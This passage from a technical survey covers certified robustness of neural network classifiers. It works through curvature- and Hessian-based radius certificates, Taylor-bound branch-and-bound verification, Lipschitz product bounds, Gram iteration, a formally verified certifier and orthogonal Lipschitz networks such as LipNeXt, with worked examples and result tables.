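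Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for d gives the corrected radius:

ρ = 2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

For the counterexample, ‖g‖ = 0.231 and D = 0.693.

| Allowed increase in loss | Published bound | Corrected radius | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0299 | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |
| 0.288 (enough to change the label) | 1.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The formula also applies to the toy classifier with scores 3x₁ and 4x₁ + 5x₂, if we treat the input as the features. At (1, 1), D = √26 and ‖g‖ is about 0.013. Keeping the loss below log 2 then gives a radius of 0.46, which is sound but smaller than the 0.63 from the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

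For a deep network, ρ limits changes to the features, not to the input. Dividing it by a proved Lipschitz constant L for the feature extractor gives a radius in the input space. An estimate of L from random probes would not be enough. The formula contains no trace, and everything in it except L can be computed exactly from the last layer. A certificate based on the input Hessian bounds curvature with respect to the input directly, and it too must keep the gradient term.

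### Tests on trained networks

To test whether the missing term matters in practice, Opazo trained five ResNets on CIFAR-10 and took 2,048 test images. For each of the 10,240 combinations of network and image, Opazo moved the features by a set fraction of their length in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The table compares the results with the curvature term ½t²κ, using median ratios.

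| Change, as a fraction of feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the curvature term | Gradient term ÷ curvature term | Corrected bound ÷ actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38 |

The corrected bound held in all 71,680 measurements, including those at step sizes not shown here. It becomes loose for larger changes because it uses the worst possible curvature, D²/4, whereas a confident prediction has very little curvature. For a change of 1%, the bound was typically 38 times the actual increase.

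With a tolerance of 0.1, a radius based on the curvature term alone was too large in 24% of cases. The published certificate also has a third-order term, so this is not its failure rate. That term grows with the sixth power of L and could make the published radius much smaller for a real network. The bound would still not be valid in general, because the gradient term is larger than any quadratic or cubic term when the change is small enough.

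Walter and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to Opazo's paper, which came out in September 2026. Opazo's objection does not affect their more general inequality in step 3, which keeps the gradient term.

### Same predictions, different sharpness

Opazo also identified a separate defect. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all of an input's scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The trace doesn't change either, but ‖W‖_F² does, so κ can take very different values for networks that make identical predictions.

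In the counterexample, adding 10 to both weights multiplies κ by about 446. The published radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 falls from 0.0299 to 0.0014 but is still more than three times too large. The natural remedy is to subtract the average row from every row, which minimizes κ. This removes the ambiguity but raises the false radius to 0.042. Opazo's corrected radius avoids both problems because D depends only on differences between rows.

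The ambiguity was modest in ordinary trained networks. For the five ResNets, κ started 10–12% above its smallest possible value and moved towards that minimum during training. But fixing one class's row at zero, a standard way of writing such classifiers, doubles κ on average over the choice of class.

The ambiguity matters more when κ is a training penalty, as in earlier work by Han and colleagues on how networks come to generalise. Opazo built 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions but a deliberately extreme, hundredfold difference in κ. After both networks in each pair took one identical training step, their predictions differed in every pair. In the five pairs of fully trained CIFAR-10 ResNets, the probability of some class differed by at least 0.99. When Opazo subtracted the average row before computing the penalty, the predictions within each pair remained identical to within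 rounding error.

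## Certificates from bounds on curvature over a region

A bound on the input Hessian can support a sound certificate if it is proven for every input in a region. Such a bound limits how fast the slope of the gap between two scores can change. Together with the gap's value and slope at one input, it therefore limits how far the gap can fall nearby. The proofs use the network's weights, without sampling, and most require smooth activation functions.

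### A radius from a slope and a curvature bound

Let f be the predicted class's score minus a rival's score. At the input x, let m be the value of f and g the length of its gradient. Let K be an upper bound on the spectral norm of f's input Hessian throughout a region around x. (K was the number of classes in earlier sections.) In any direction, f falls at a rate of at most g to begin with, and that rate can grow by at most K per unit of distance. Over a distance t, the gap therefore falls by at most gt + ½Kt². Setting this equal to m and solving for t gives the certified radius for this rival:

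r = (√(g² + 2Km) − g)/K.

With m = 1, g = 1 and K = 0.5, the radius is 0.83. If we know only that f has a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, the radius is m/L = 0.5. The flatness radius would be 2, because it mistakenly omits the gradient term.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived this formula and a condition for when it beats the Lipschitz certificate, which simplifies to

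K ≤ 2L(L − g)/m.

In the example, any K up to 4 is enough. The curvature certificate works well when the slope at x is much gentler than the steepest slope anywhere. Its radius is at most L/g times the Lipschitz radius, because even with K = 0 it is only m/g.

We can also use the same K to prove that the label changes within a certain distance. Moving straight down the gradient lowers the gap by at least gt − ½Kt², which reaches 1 at t = 2 in the example, so the nearest change of label is between 0.83 and 2 away. Entesari and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy. At a radius of 0.14, they certified 47.16% of the test images and proved that no method could certify more than 49.74%. A standard attack had already given a tighter upper limit of 48.46%.

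The full certified radius is the smallest radius over all rival classes. If the bound K holds only within a distance R of x, the certified radius cannot exceed R. Brau and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz certificate takes one forward pass. A curvature certificate also needs the gradient of every gap, which takes nine reverse passes for ten classes.

### Bounding the Hessian from the weights

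Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the input Hessian of a smooth network in closed form:

H = Σ_ℓ B_ℓᵀ D_ℓ B_ℓ.

The sum runs over the hidden layers. B_ℓ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ's pre-activations with respect to the network's input. D_ℓ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each neuron is the second derivative of its activation function multiplied by the derivative of f with respect to the neuron's output. All the curvature comes from the activation functions. A neuron contributes more if the input strongly affects it and if it strongly affects the output.

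Each factor has a bound that doesn't depend on x. The activation's second derivative is at most 0.25 in absolute value for softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), 0.096 for the sigmoid and 0.77 for tanh. The spectral norm of B_ℓ is at most the product of the weight matrices' spectral norms up to layer ℓ, times the largest slope of each activation in between. A similar product of the weights' absolute values limits each neuron's effect on the output. Combining these bounds gives a K that holds for every input.

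For the one-neuron network f(x) = −tanh(10x − 5), the gap at x = 0 is almost 1, the slope is 0.0018 in absolute value, and the label changes at x = 0.5. The curvature bound K = 0.77 × 10² = 77 gives a certified radius of 0.16, compared with 0.10 from the Lipschitz constant of 10.

For deeper networks, the products can become very large. Singla and Feizi compared K with the largest Hessian eigenvalues they measured at test images for sigmoid networks adversarially trained on handwritten digits. Both columns are averages over pairs of classes.

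| Layers | Penalty on K in training | Largest measured eigenvalue | Proved K | Images certified at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 7.2 | 72 | 95.0% |
| 3 | no | 19.2 | 3,295 | 0% |
| 4 | no | 87 | 343,582 | 0% |
| 2 | yes | 2.8 | 5.5 | 95.6% |
| 3 | yes | 2.0 | 8.7 | 95.0% |
| 4 | yes | 1.7 | 10.2 | 93.4% |

Adding K to the training loss made the certificate useful at every depth and lowered the four-layer network's ordinary accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.8%.

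These percentages come from a slightly stronger method than the formula above. For a number η, the method computes the minimum over all inputs x′ of ½‖x′ − x‖² + ηf(x′). Any x′ where the label changes has f(x′) = 0, so this minimum is never more than half the squared distance to the nearest such point. If η is between −1/K and 1/K, the curvature of the first term outweighs that of the second, so the function is convex and a simple iteration finds its minimum. If the x′ that attains the minimum lies where the label changes, it is the nearest such point, and the certificate is exact. With stronger penalties on K, this happened for 44% of images with two-layer networks, 23% with three-layer networks and 20% with four-layer networks.

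Two details weaken the reported guarantees. Singla and Feizi considered only the class with the second-highest score, although another class may have a closer decision boundary. They also estimated the spectral norms with 25 steps of power iteration, which could make K slightly too small, though the norms are easy to compute exactly for these 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrices.

### Composing layers and narrowing the region

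Entesari and colleagues build the bound one layer at a time. Suppose an inner function with Lipschitz constant L₁ and curvature bound K₁ feeds into an outer function with constants L₂ and K₂. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the combination is the product of the two Jacobians, and it changes when either factor does. This gives

K ≤ L₂K₁ + K₂L₁².

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the curvature bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' bounds, so it no longer grows exponentially with depth. The rule also covers convolutional and residual layers.

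On CIFAR-10, an earlier method that trains networks for large Lipschitz certificates certified 42.7% of images at a radius of 0.14 and 12.6% at 0.42. Training the same six-layer architecture with a penalty on the composed curvature bound raised these figures to 52.1% and 29.2%. In a network whose layers already had Lipschitz constants of at most 1, the penalty raised the share certified at 0.42 from 26.5% to 31.6%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%.

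*Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) computes K for a limited region. It bounds the values that can enter each activation function when the input stays in the region, then uses the largest second derivative over those values. In the one-neuron network, limiting x to within 0.3 of zero keeps 10x − 5 between −8 and −2, where tanh is nearly flat. K drops from 77 to 13.6, and the formula gives a radius of 0.38. This K holds only up to a distance of 0.3, so the certified radius is 0.3, almost twice the earlier 0.16.

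*Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) bounds every entry of the Hessian over a box of inputs. The method replaces each number in the calculation with an interval that must contain it. For example, multiplying a value in [1, 2] by one in [−1, 3] gives a value in [−2, 6]. This gives an interval for each entry, and the largest row sum of absolute values that the intervals allow is an upper bound on the spectral norm. The intervals widen as the calculation passes through the layers, so the program divides the box into smaller ones where the bounds are too loose. The published experiments have only one or two input dimensions.

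### Taylor bounds of zeroth, first and second order

A single K has to cover the sharpest bend in the region, even if the function is almost straight at x. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, also use the Hessian at the centre of the region and a limit on how quickly it can change. Their method, HITAB, bounds the largest value that a smooth network's output can reach within a distance ε of the centre. To certify a label, we can apply it to −f. The rise above the value at the centre is then at most:

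- Lε, from the Lipschitz constant alone (zeroth order);
- gε + ½Kε², from the gradient at the centre and the curvature bound (first order);
- gε + ½λε² + ⅙Mε³, from the gradient and Hessian at the centre (second order).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the centre, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. M is a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian, so moving the input a distance s changes the Hessian by at most Ms in spectral norm. The last term bounds how far the function can rise above its second-order approximation at the centre. Along any line from the centre, the curvature at distance s exceeds its value at the centre by at most Ms. Integrating along the line gives an excess slope of at most ½Ms², and integrating again gives an excess rise of at most ⅙Ms³.

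The second-order bound maximises each term separately, although the gradient and the top eigenvector may point in different directions. Entesari and Fazlyab found that maximising more precisely improved the bound only modestly given the extra computation required.

The second-order bound is at least as tight as the first-order one when ε ≤ 3(K − λ)/M, and the first-order bound is at least as tight as the zeroth-order one when ε ≤ 2(L − g)/K. In the one-neuron network, the third derivative of tanh is at most 2 in absolute value, so M = 2 × 10³ = 2,000. The thresholds are 0.115 and 0.26, respectively. The table shows how far each bound allows the gap to fall, starting from x = 0.

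| Distance | Zeroth order | First order | Second order | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.096 | 0.042 | 0.00016 |
| 0.15 | 1.50 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.0017 |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 3.46 | 9.00 | 0.036 |

Each bound is the tightest at one of the three distances. All three are valid, so HITAB computes them all and uses the smallest. The bounds are far above the true fall because L, K and M are global constants, which must be large enough to cover the sharp bend near x = 0.5.

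To compute M, Entesari and Fazlyab again work layer by layer. Their rule follows the pattern of the third derivative of a composition u(v(x)) in one variable:

u‴·(v′)³ + 3u″·v′·v″ + u′·v‴.

The bounds on the corresponding terms for each layer use the Lipschitz and curvature constants computed for the layers before it. These constants multiply across layers, so M can become very loose in deep networks, as K does.

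### Splitting the region in a complete verifier

If the bound over a region is too loose, a verifier can split the region and bound each part. HITAB does this with branch and bound. It keeps a list of boxes that together cover all the allowed inputs, and repeatedly splits the box with the largest upper bound and bounds the pieces. It also tracks the largest value that the network is known to reach, and stops when this value is within a chosen tolerance of the largest remaining upper bound. A verifier that can reach any tolerance, given enough time, is called complete.

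Higher-order bounds need fewer splits because their error shrinks faster. Halving the width of a box halves the zeroth-order term Lε, divides the first-order term ½Kε² by four, and divides the second-order remainder ⅙Mε³ by eight.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on a simulated drone whose state is six numbers giving its position and velocity. The controller was a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained to imitate a slower controller that steers around two obstacles. The verifier had to bound every state the drone could reach over ten time steps, or one second of flight. The researchers compared the results with those from Sharifi and Fazlyab's first-order bound.

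| Tolerance | Bound | Boxes | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | First order | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | HITAB | 119,700 | 109 |
| 0.001 | First order | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | HITAB | 434,800 | 531 |

At the looser tolerance, HITAB was about three times as fast. At the tighter one, it needed about a quarter as many boxes, but each took about 3.6 times as long, so the total time differed by only 24 seconds, less than the variation between runs. Sharifi and Fazlyab had reported 455 seconds at that tolerance for their first-order method when they used a slower but tighter way of computing the Lipschitz constants. The timings come from separate experiments, but they suggest that tighter constants can help as much as a higher-order bound.

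In their earlier test on the same drone benchmark, with a tolerance of 0.01, the first-order bound itself reduced the number of boxes from 4.89 million to 0.93 million and the time from 679 to 386 seconds. Verification time still rose steeply with depth. On random tanh networks with two inputs, the first-order verifier took 0.05 seconds with one hidden layer, 1.9 with two and 47.5 with three.

These methods suit controllers better than image classifiers because controllers have few inputs. Halving a box along each of its six dimensions gives 64 smaller boxes, but halving one along all 784 dimensions of a 784-pixel image would give about 10²³⁶. The formula for boxes also multiplies the λ term by the number of inputs, because the corners of a box are farther from its centre than the sides are.

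Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use similar bounds to verify a Lyapunov function, whose decrease along every trajectory proves that a system is stable. They build the networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, which lets them bound the second and third derivatives explicitly. They test the method on six simulated systems, including a robot arm and a cart balancing a pole.

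### Replacing K with a Hutchinson estimate

Hutchinson's estimator could measure a Hessian's trace at x with a few Hessian-vector products, but the trace can be zero when the curvature is large. Consider the gap

f(x) = 1 − x₁ − ¼x₁² + ¼x₂².

At the origin, m = 1 and g = 1. The Hessian has eigenvalues −0.5 and 0.5 everywhere, so the correct K is 0.5. This gives a radius of 0.83, which is exact because the label changes at (0.83, 0). The trace is zero, and so is the estimate from every sign probe. Using zero as K would give a radius of 1, which is too large.

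The trace of H² avoids the cancellation because it equals the squared Frobenius norm. Any sign probe z gives ‖Hz‖² = 0.5 here, so the Frobenius norm is 0.71 and the radius is 0.78. That radius is sound, but only because the Hessian of this function is the same at every input. The Frobenius norm can also be a very loose bound on the spectral norm. With 784 inputs and every eigenvalue equal to 0.5 or −0.5, it would be 14 and the radius would fall to 0.31, which is less than the 0.5 from a Lipschitz constant of 2.

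Even the exact Hessian at x cannot replace K for a real network. In the one-neuron network, the second derivative at x = 0 is 0.036 in absolute value. Using this value as K in the formula gives a radius of 7.4, although the label changes at 0.5.

Measuring the Hessian's eigenvalues at many inputs gives only a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue in the region. For Singla and Feizi's four-layer network trained without the curvature penalty, using the largest measured eigenvalue as K instead of the proved bound could make the radius up to 63 times larger. The measurements are not enough to determine how much of this difference comes from a loose bound and how much from high curvature between the test images. For the network trained with the penalty, using the measured value could make the radius at most 2.5 times as large.

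Random probes could still help with the second-order Taylor bound, because λ describes only the centre of each box and M accounts for the rest of the box. Entesari and Fazlyab compute λ from the full Hessian, which takes only six Hessian-vector products for the drone. For larger networks, they suggest estimating λ with power iteration or the Lanczos method. Both methods can underestimate λ, which would make the verifier unsound.

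A probabilistic upper bound would be safer, though the allowed failure probability has to be split across all the boxes. With 434,800 boxes and a total of 1%, each box is allowed only about 2 in 100 million. With 20 Hessian-vector products per box, the repeated-multiplication bound would be about 2.4 times the Hessian's spectral norm when one eigenvalue dominates. The extra looseness matters little in small boxes, where ½λε² is small, but M would still need a proof.

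### Why ReLU networks need other methods

ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input Hessian is zero inside each piece and undefined at the kinks between pieces, where the gradient jumps, so no finite K can bound how quickly the gradient changes there.

For example, the gap f(x) = 1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.1) has zero slope and zero curvature at x = 0. A Hutchinson estimate of its Hessian there would be exactly zero, which would imply an unlimited radius, but the label changes at x = 0.2. The Lipschitz constant of 10 gives a sound radius of 0.1.

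Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation helps only if the approximation does not follow ReLU too closely. The function log(1 + e^(βx))/β approaches ReLU as β grows, but its largest second derivative, β/4, grows too. In this example K becomes 2.5β, so the curvature certificate is worse than the Lipschitz one once β exceeds about 80.

A jump in the second derivative is less serious. The exponential linear unit, in its usual form, has a continuous slope but no second derivative at zero. Entesari and colleagues' method covers this activation because it bounds how fast the Jacobian changes without computing a Hessian.

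Singla and Feizi handled ReLU networks with one hidden layer by finding a quadratic lower bound on the gap within a given ball. This gave an average certificate of 0.59, compared with 0.50 from an established method based on linear bounds. They also proved that randomized smoothing bounds the curvature of any two-class classifier, including a ReLU network. If the noise has standard deviation s, the probability that the noisy classifier chooses a given class has an input Hessian with spectral norm at most 1/s². A certificate based on this bound is still probabilistic.

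## Lipschitz networks: certificates from layer spectral norms

Multiplying the spectral norms of a network's layers gives a proven upper bound on its Lipschitz constant that holds at every input, including for ReLU networks. Researchers use this bound to certify image classifiers with billions of weights, with no chance of failure from random sampling. The product is usually far too large to be useful for an ordinary network, so researchers design or train the network to keep it small.

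### The product bound

A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies ReLU. Take two inputs a distance d apart. Multiplying by W leaves them at most ‖W‖₂·d apart, adding b shifts both equally, and ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The outputs are therefore at most ‖W‖₂·d apart. Repeating the argument for each of n layers gives

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ‖₂.

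The bound holds for any two inputs, so it covers every input an attacker could choose. An engineer computes the bound once, and each certificate then takes a single forward pass to find the margin.

The bound can be tightened at the last layer, because the difference between two scores depends on the last weight matrix only through the difference between two of its rows. Multiplying the length of that row difference by the spectral norms of the earlier layers gives a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes, with no factor of √2. The toy classifier has only one layer, so its constant is the length of the row difference, √26, and the certified radius rises from 0.63 to the exact value of 1.18.

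### Dead neurons, biases and rescaling

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the product of layer spectral norms was between 100 and more than 10²⁰ times too large, and uses small examples to explain why the bound is loose.

A dead neuron gives the same output for every input. If y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y), then y is never negative, so z is always zero. The true Lipschitz constant of the map from x to z is 0, but the product of the layers' spectral norms is 1,000,000.

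Biases determine whether neurons reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose 100 hidden neurons each receive x with weight 1, and their output weights alternate between −1 and 1. Both weight matrices have norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100 whatever the biases are. If every bias is 1, the neurons cancel in pairs and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, half the neurons switch on at x = −1 and the other half at x = 1. Between those points, the active neurons all have the same output weight, so nothing cancels and the true constant is 50.

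Rescaling weights can make the product of the layers' spectral norms arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. If two consecutive weight matrices are both the 2 × 2 identity, doing this to one neuron between them raises the product of their norms from 1 to 100.

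Rescaling can also tighten the bound. An optimiser can search for the scale factors that minimise the product, and any positive factors give a valid bound.

### Semidefinite bounds

Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can tighten the bound further by using a constraint on ReLU neurons that the product leaves out. When a neuron's input rises, its output rises by between zero and the same amount, so if the input changes by u and the output by v, then v² ≤ uv. The program assigns a nonnegative weight to each neuron's inequality and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable bound on the Lipschitz constant.

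These bounds differ for the function f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). The plain product is √13 × √2 ≈ 5.10, and the best rescaling lowers it to 5. Semidefinite programming gives 3, because the second neuron can only offset the first. The true constant is 1, because both neurons switch on at x = 0 and the slope is then 3 − 2. The semidefinite bound does not depend on biases, so it must also hold for functions such as ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x − 1), whose slope reaches 3.

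Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a three-layer network with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The plain product was 26.78. Rescaling lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method that works through the network one layer at a time, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the plain product in about a ninth of the time. For a given margin, the certified radius is 22% larger with rescaling than with the plain product, and 50% larger with ECLipsE. The network's true constant is unknown, so even 17.88 may be loose.

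### Penalising the product during training

Training can also remove much of the looseness. Kuang and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks on MNIST with a penalty on the product of the layer spectral norms, adjusting the penalty to keep the product below a chosen limit. They compared these networks with Sandwich, a design that builds the semidefinite condition into its layers. The penalised network's training loss was 7.5 times Sandwich's at a limit of 10, but slightly lower than Sandwich's at limits of about 60 or more.

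Kuang and colleagues also replaced ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of each value. Its slope vector, (−sin x, cos x), always has length 1, so neurons cannot go dead. The activation also makes biases unnecessary, because sin(x + b) = cos b · sin x + sin b · cos x. The next layer's weights can therefore produce the effect of a bias, and the product of the layers' spectral norms includes it. This network had the lowest training loss of six methods at seven of the ten limits tested. The paper doesn't report certified accuracy, and test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method, so it is unclear how much the lower loss would improve certificates.

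### Gram iteration

The product is a proved bound only if none of the layer norms is too small, which rules out power iteration because it approaches the norm from below. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed a method that approaches it from above:

1. Start with G = W.
2. Replace G with GᵀG, and repeat this t times in total.
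3. Compute the Frobenius norm of G and take its 2ᵗ-th root.

Each repetition squares the singular values, so after t repetitions the singular values of G are those of W, σᵢ, raised to the power 2ᵗ. The Frobenius norm of G is at least its largest singular value, so the 2ᵗ-th root of that norm is at least σ₁. Stopping after any number of repetitions therefore still gives an upper bound on σ₁.

For the toy Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the spectral norm is √45 ≈ 6.7082.

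| Repetitions | Rows of G | Frobenius norm of G | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0), (4, 5) | 7.07 | 7.0711 |
| 1 | (25, 20), (20, 25) | 45.28 | 6.7288 |
| 2 | (1025, 1000), (1000, 1025) | 2,025.15 | 6.7083 |

If W has r nonzero singular values, the bound after t repetitions is at most r^(1/2^(t+1)) times the true norm. For 1,000 equal singular values, the bound starts at 32 times the true norm, but is only 11% too large after five repetitions and 0.3% after ten. The entries of G grow so quickly that, for the toy matrix, they would overflow double precision by the ninth repetition. The program therefore rescales G at each step and undoes the rescaling at the end.

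Delattre and colleagues tested the method on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. It converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 15 repetitions every time, whereas power iteration needed at least 90 and sometimes thousands.

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Written out as a matrix, a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 56 × 56 grid has about 40 billion entries. If the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits this matrix into 3,136 separate 64 × 64 blocks. The layer's spectral norm is the largest of the blocks' spectral norms, so it can be bounded by running Gram iteration on all the blocks in parallel. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends the method to zero padding, which is more common.

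Small errors in the layer norms compound when the norms are multiplied. For ResNet-152, the 2023 paper compared products of layer bounds with a reference product from 100 steps of power iteration. Gram iteration gave a product 1.9 times the reference, while two earlier methods gave products about 84,000 and 10⁹⁶ times the reference. One of those two, which used power iteration, also underestimated the spectral norm of a ResNet-18 layer, giving 2.03 when the reference was 2.05.

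### Exact traces instead of random probes

After t repetitions of Gram iteration, the squared Frobenius norm equals the trace tr((WᵀW)^(2ᵗ)). Hutchinson's estimator could approximate this trace from a few matrix-vector products, but the result could be too low. A layer's weight matrix is already in memory, so an engineer can compute the trace exactly. Each repetition takes as much work as hundreds or thousands of matrix-vector products, but the computation runs only once for the whole network, not once per image.

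Random upper bounds are also too loose to multiply together. For a matrix with a stable rank of 220, the repeated-multiplication bound with 20 matrix-vector products is on average up to 1.31 times the true norm. Over ten such layers, the overestimate could reach a factor of about 15, and each layer would add a chance that a bound falls below the true norm. Ten Gram iterations per layer, on ten layers with 784 columns each, would give a product at most about 3% too large.

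### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

A program can have bugs even when the theorem behind it is correct, so Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that code meets a stated specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then changing the corresponding input by ε or less cannot change the label. The proof assumes some standard facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

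The program uses Gram iteration to bound each layer's spectral norm, then uses these bounds to compute a Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. It certifies an output if the top class's score exceeds every other class's by more than ε times the constant for that pair.

The program represents numbers as exact fractions, which would become extremely long under repeated squaring, so at each step it rescales the matrix and cuts every entry to 16 decimal places. If E is the matrix of discarded parts, the norm before cutting is at most the norm after cutting plus ‖E‖₂. The program adds an upper bound on ‖E‖₂ to the result, so cutting digits can only loosen the final bound. For square roots, it repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with (r + x/r)/2, which is never below √x.

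These precautions address real failures. The earlier certifier that Tobler and colleagues attacked used power iteration, dividing each vector by its length plus 10⁻⁹ to avoid division by zero. When a layer's weights are small enough, the added 10⁻⁹ dominates, and the estimated norm is far too low. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves a ReLU network's predictions unchanged. They then found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A separate bug made the program certify, at any radius, inputs whose output scores were all equal, even though such inputs lie exactly on the boundary between classes.

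The table gives the verified program's results on a laptop. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the program certifies. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

| Data | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Radius | Time to compute the constants | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 98.4% | 0.3 | 17 minutes | 95.40% |
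| Fashion-MNIST | 1,664 | 89.1% | 0.25 | 20 minutes | 79.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 57.7% | 0.141 | 19 hours | 35.95% |

After that, each certificate takes about 8 milliseconds. CIFAR-10 takes much longer because its images have 3,072 values, so Gram iteration on the first layer uses 3,072 × 3,072 matrices. Starting from the transposed weight matrix, which has the same norm, would reduce these to 512 × 512. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

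The proof also assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers, but a deployed network rounds at every step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* gives counterexamples to a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. An attacker who chooses the weights can make it wrongly certify ordinary test images, even at commonly used radii. The paper's own certifier keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how much rounding can change the scores for any input within the radius. Accounting for rounding in this way invalidates relatively few certificates.

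### Layers with constant 1

Designers can build every layer of a network to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, instead of measuring the layer norms after training. The product of the layers' constants is then also at most 1. This does not limit which labels a classifier can assign, because dividing all its scores by a positive constant does not change its predictions.

An orthogonal matrix, which satisfies WᵀW = I, preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal, or nearly so:

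- Add a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the training loss. This brings the matrices close to orthogonal but gives no strict guarantee.
- Compute W from unconstrained parameters with a formula whose result is always orthogonal. One such formula is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. In two dimensions, it gives a rotation.
- Change the optimiser so that each update turns one orthogonal matrix into another.

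The ReLU activation has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope is zero for negative values, so many directions shrink as they pass through the layers. Designers often replace it with activations whose slopes are always 1 or −1, such as the absolute value, or with ones that sort values in pairs. The training loss must also reward large margins, or the certificates will be sound but have radii close to zero.

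### LipNeXt on ImageNet

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one and two billion weights. Each block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them one pixel up, down, left or right, and reverses the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrapped edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Every operation in a block preserves length locally, so the product bound is exact for the blocks.

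The optimiser updates an orthogonal matrix W by multiplying it by the exponential of a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. For the smallest updates, it saves time by using I + A + ½A² instead of the exponential. The updated W is then not quite orthogonal, and the largest update that uses this approximation can stretch vectors by up to 0.2 parts in a million. These errors can accumulate, so the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data.

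The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by up to 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or 1,296 values to change by one step each.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy (trained for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Accuracy (trained for 1) | Certified at 1 |
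|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The improvement is large at radius 1 but small at 36/255, where the larger LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 percentage points more than BRONet trained with extra generated images, despite having about 23 times as many weights. LipNeXt did not use generated images on ImageNet, so it may be able to improve further. On a 400-class subset, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but increasing its depth beyond 64 layers did not help.

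Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains in reduced precision, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Each of the 32 blocks multiplies by three matrices. If each matrix had a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the network's constant could be about 10% too large, and so could the certified radii. Running Gram iteration on the stored matrices after training would give an upper bound on each norm, but it would not account for rounding errors when the network runs.

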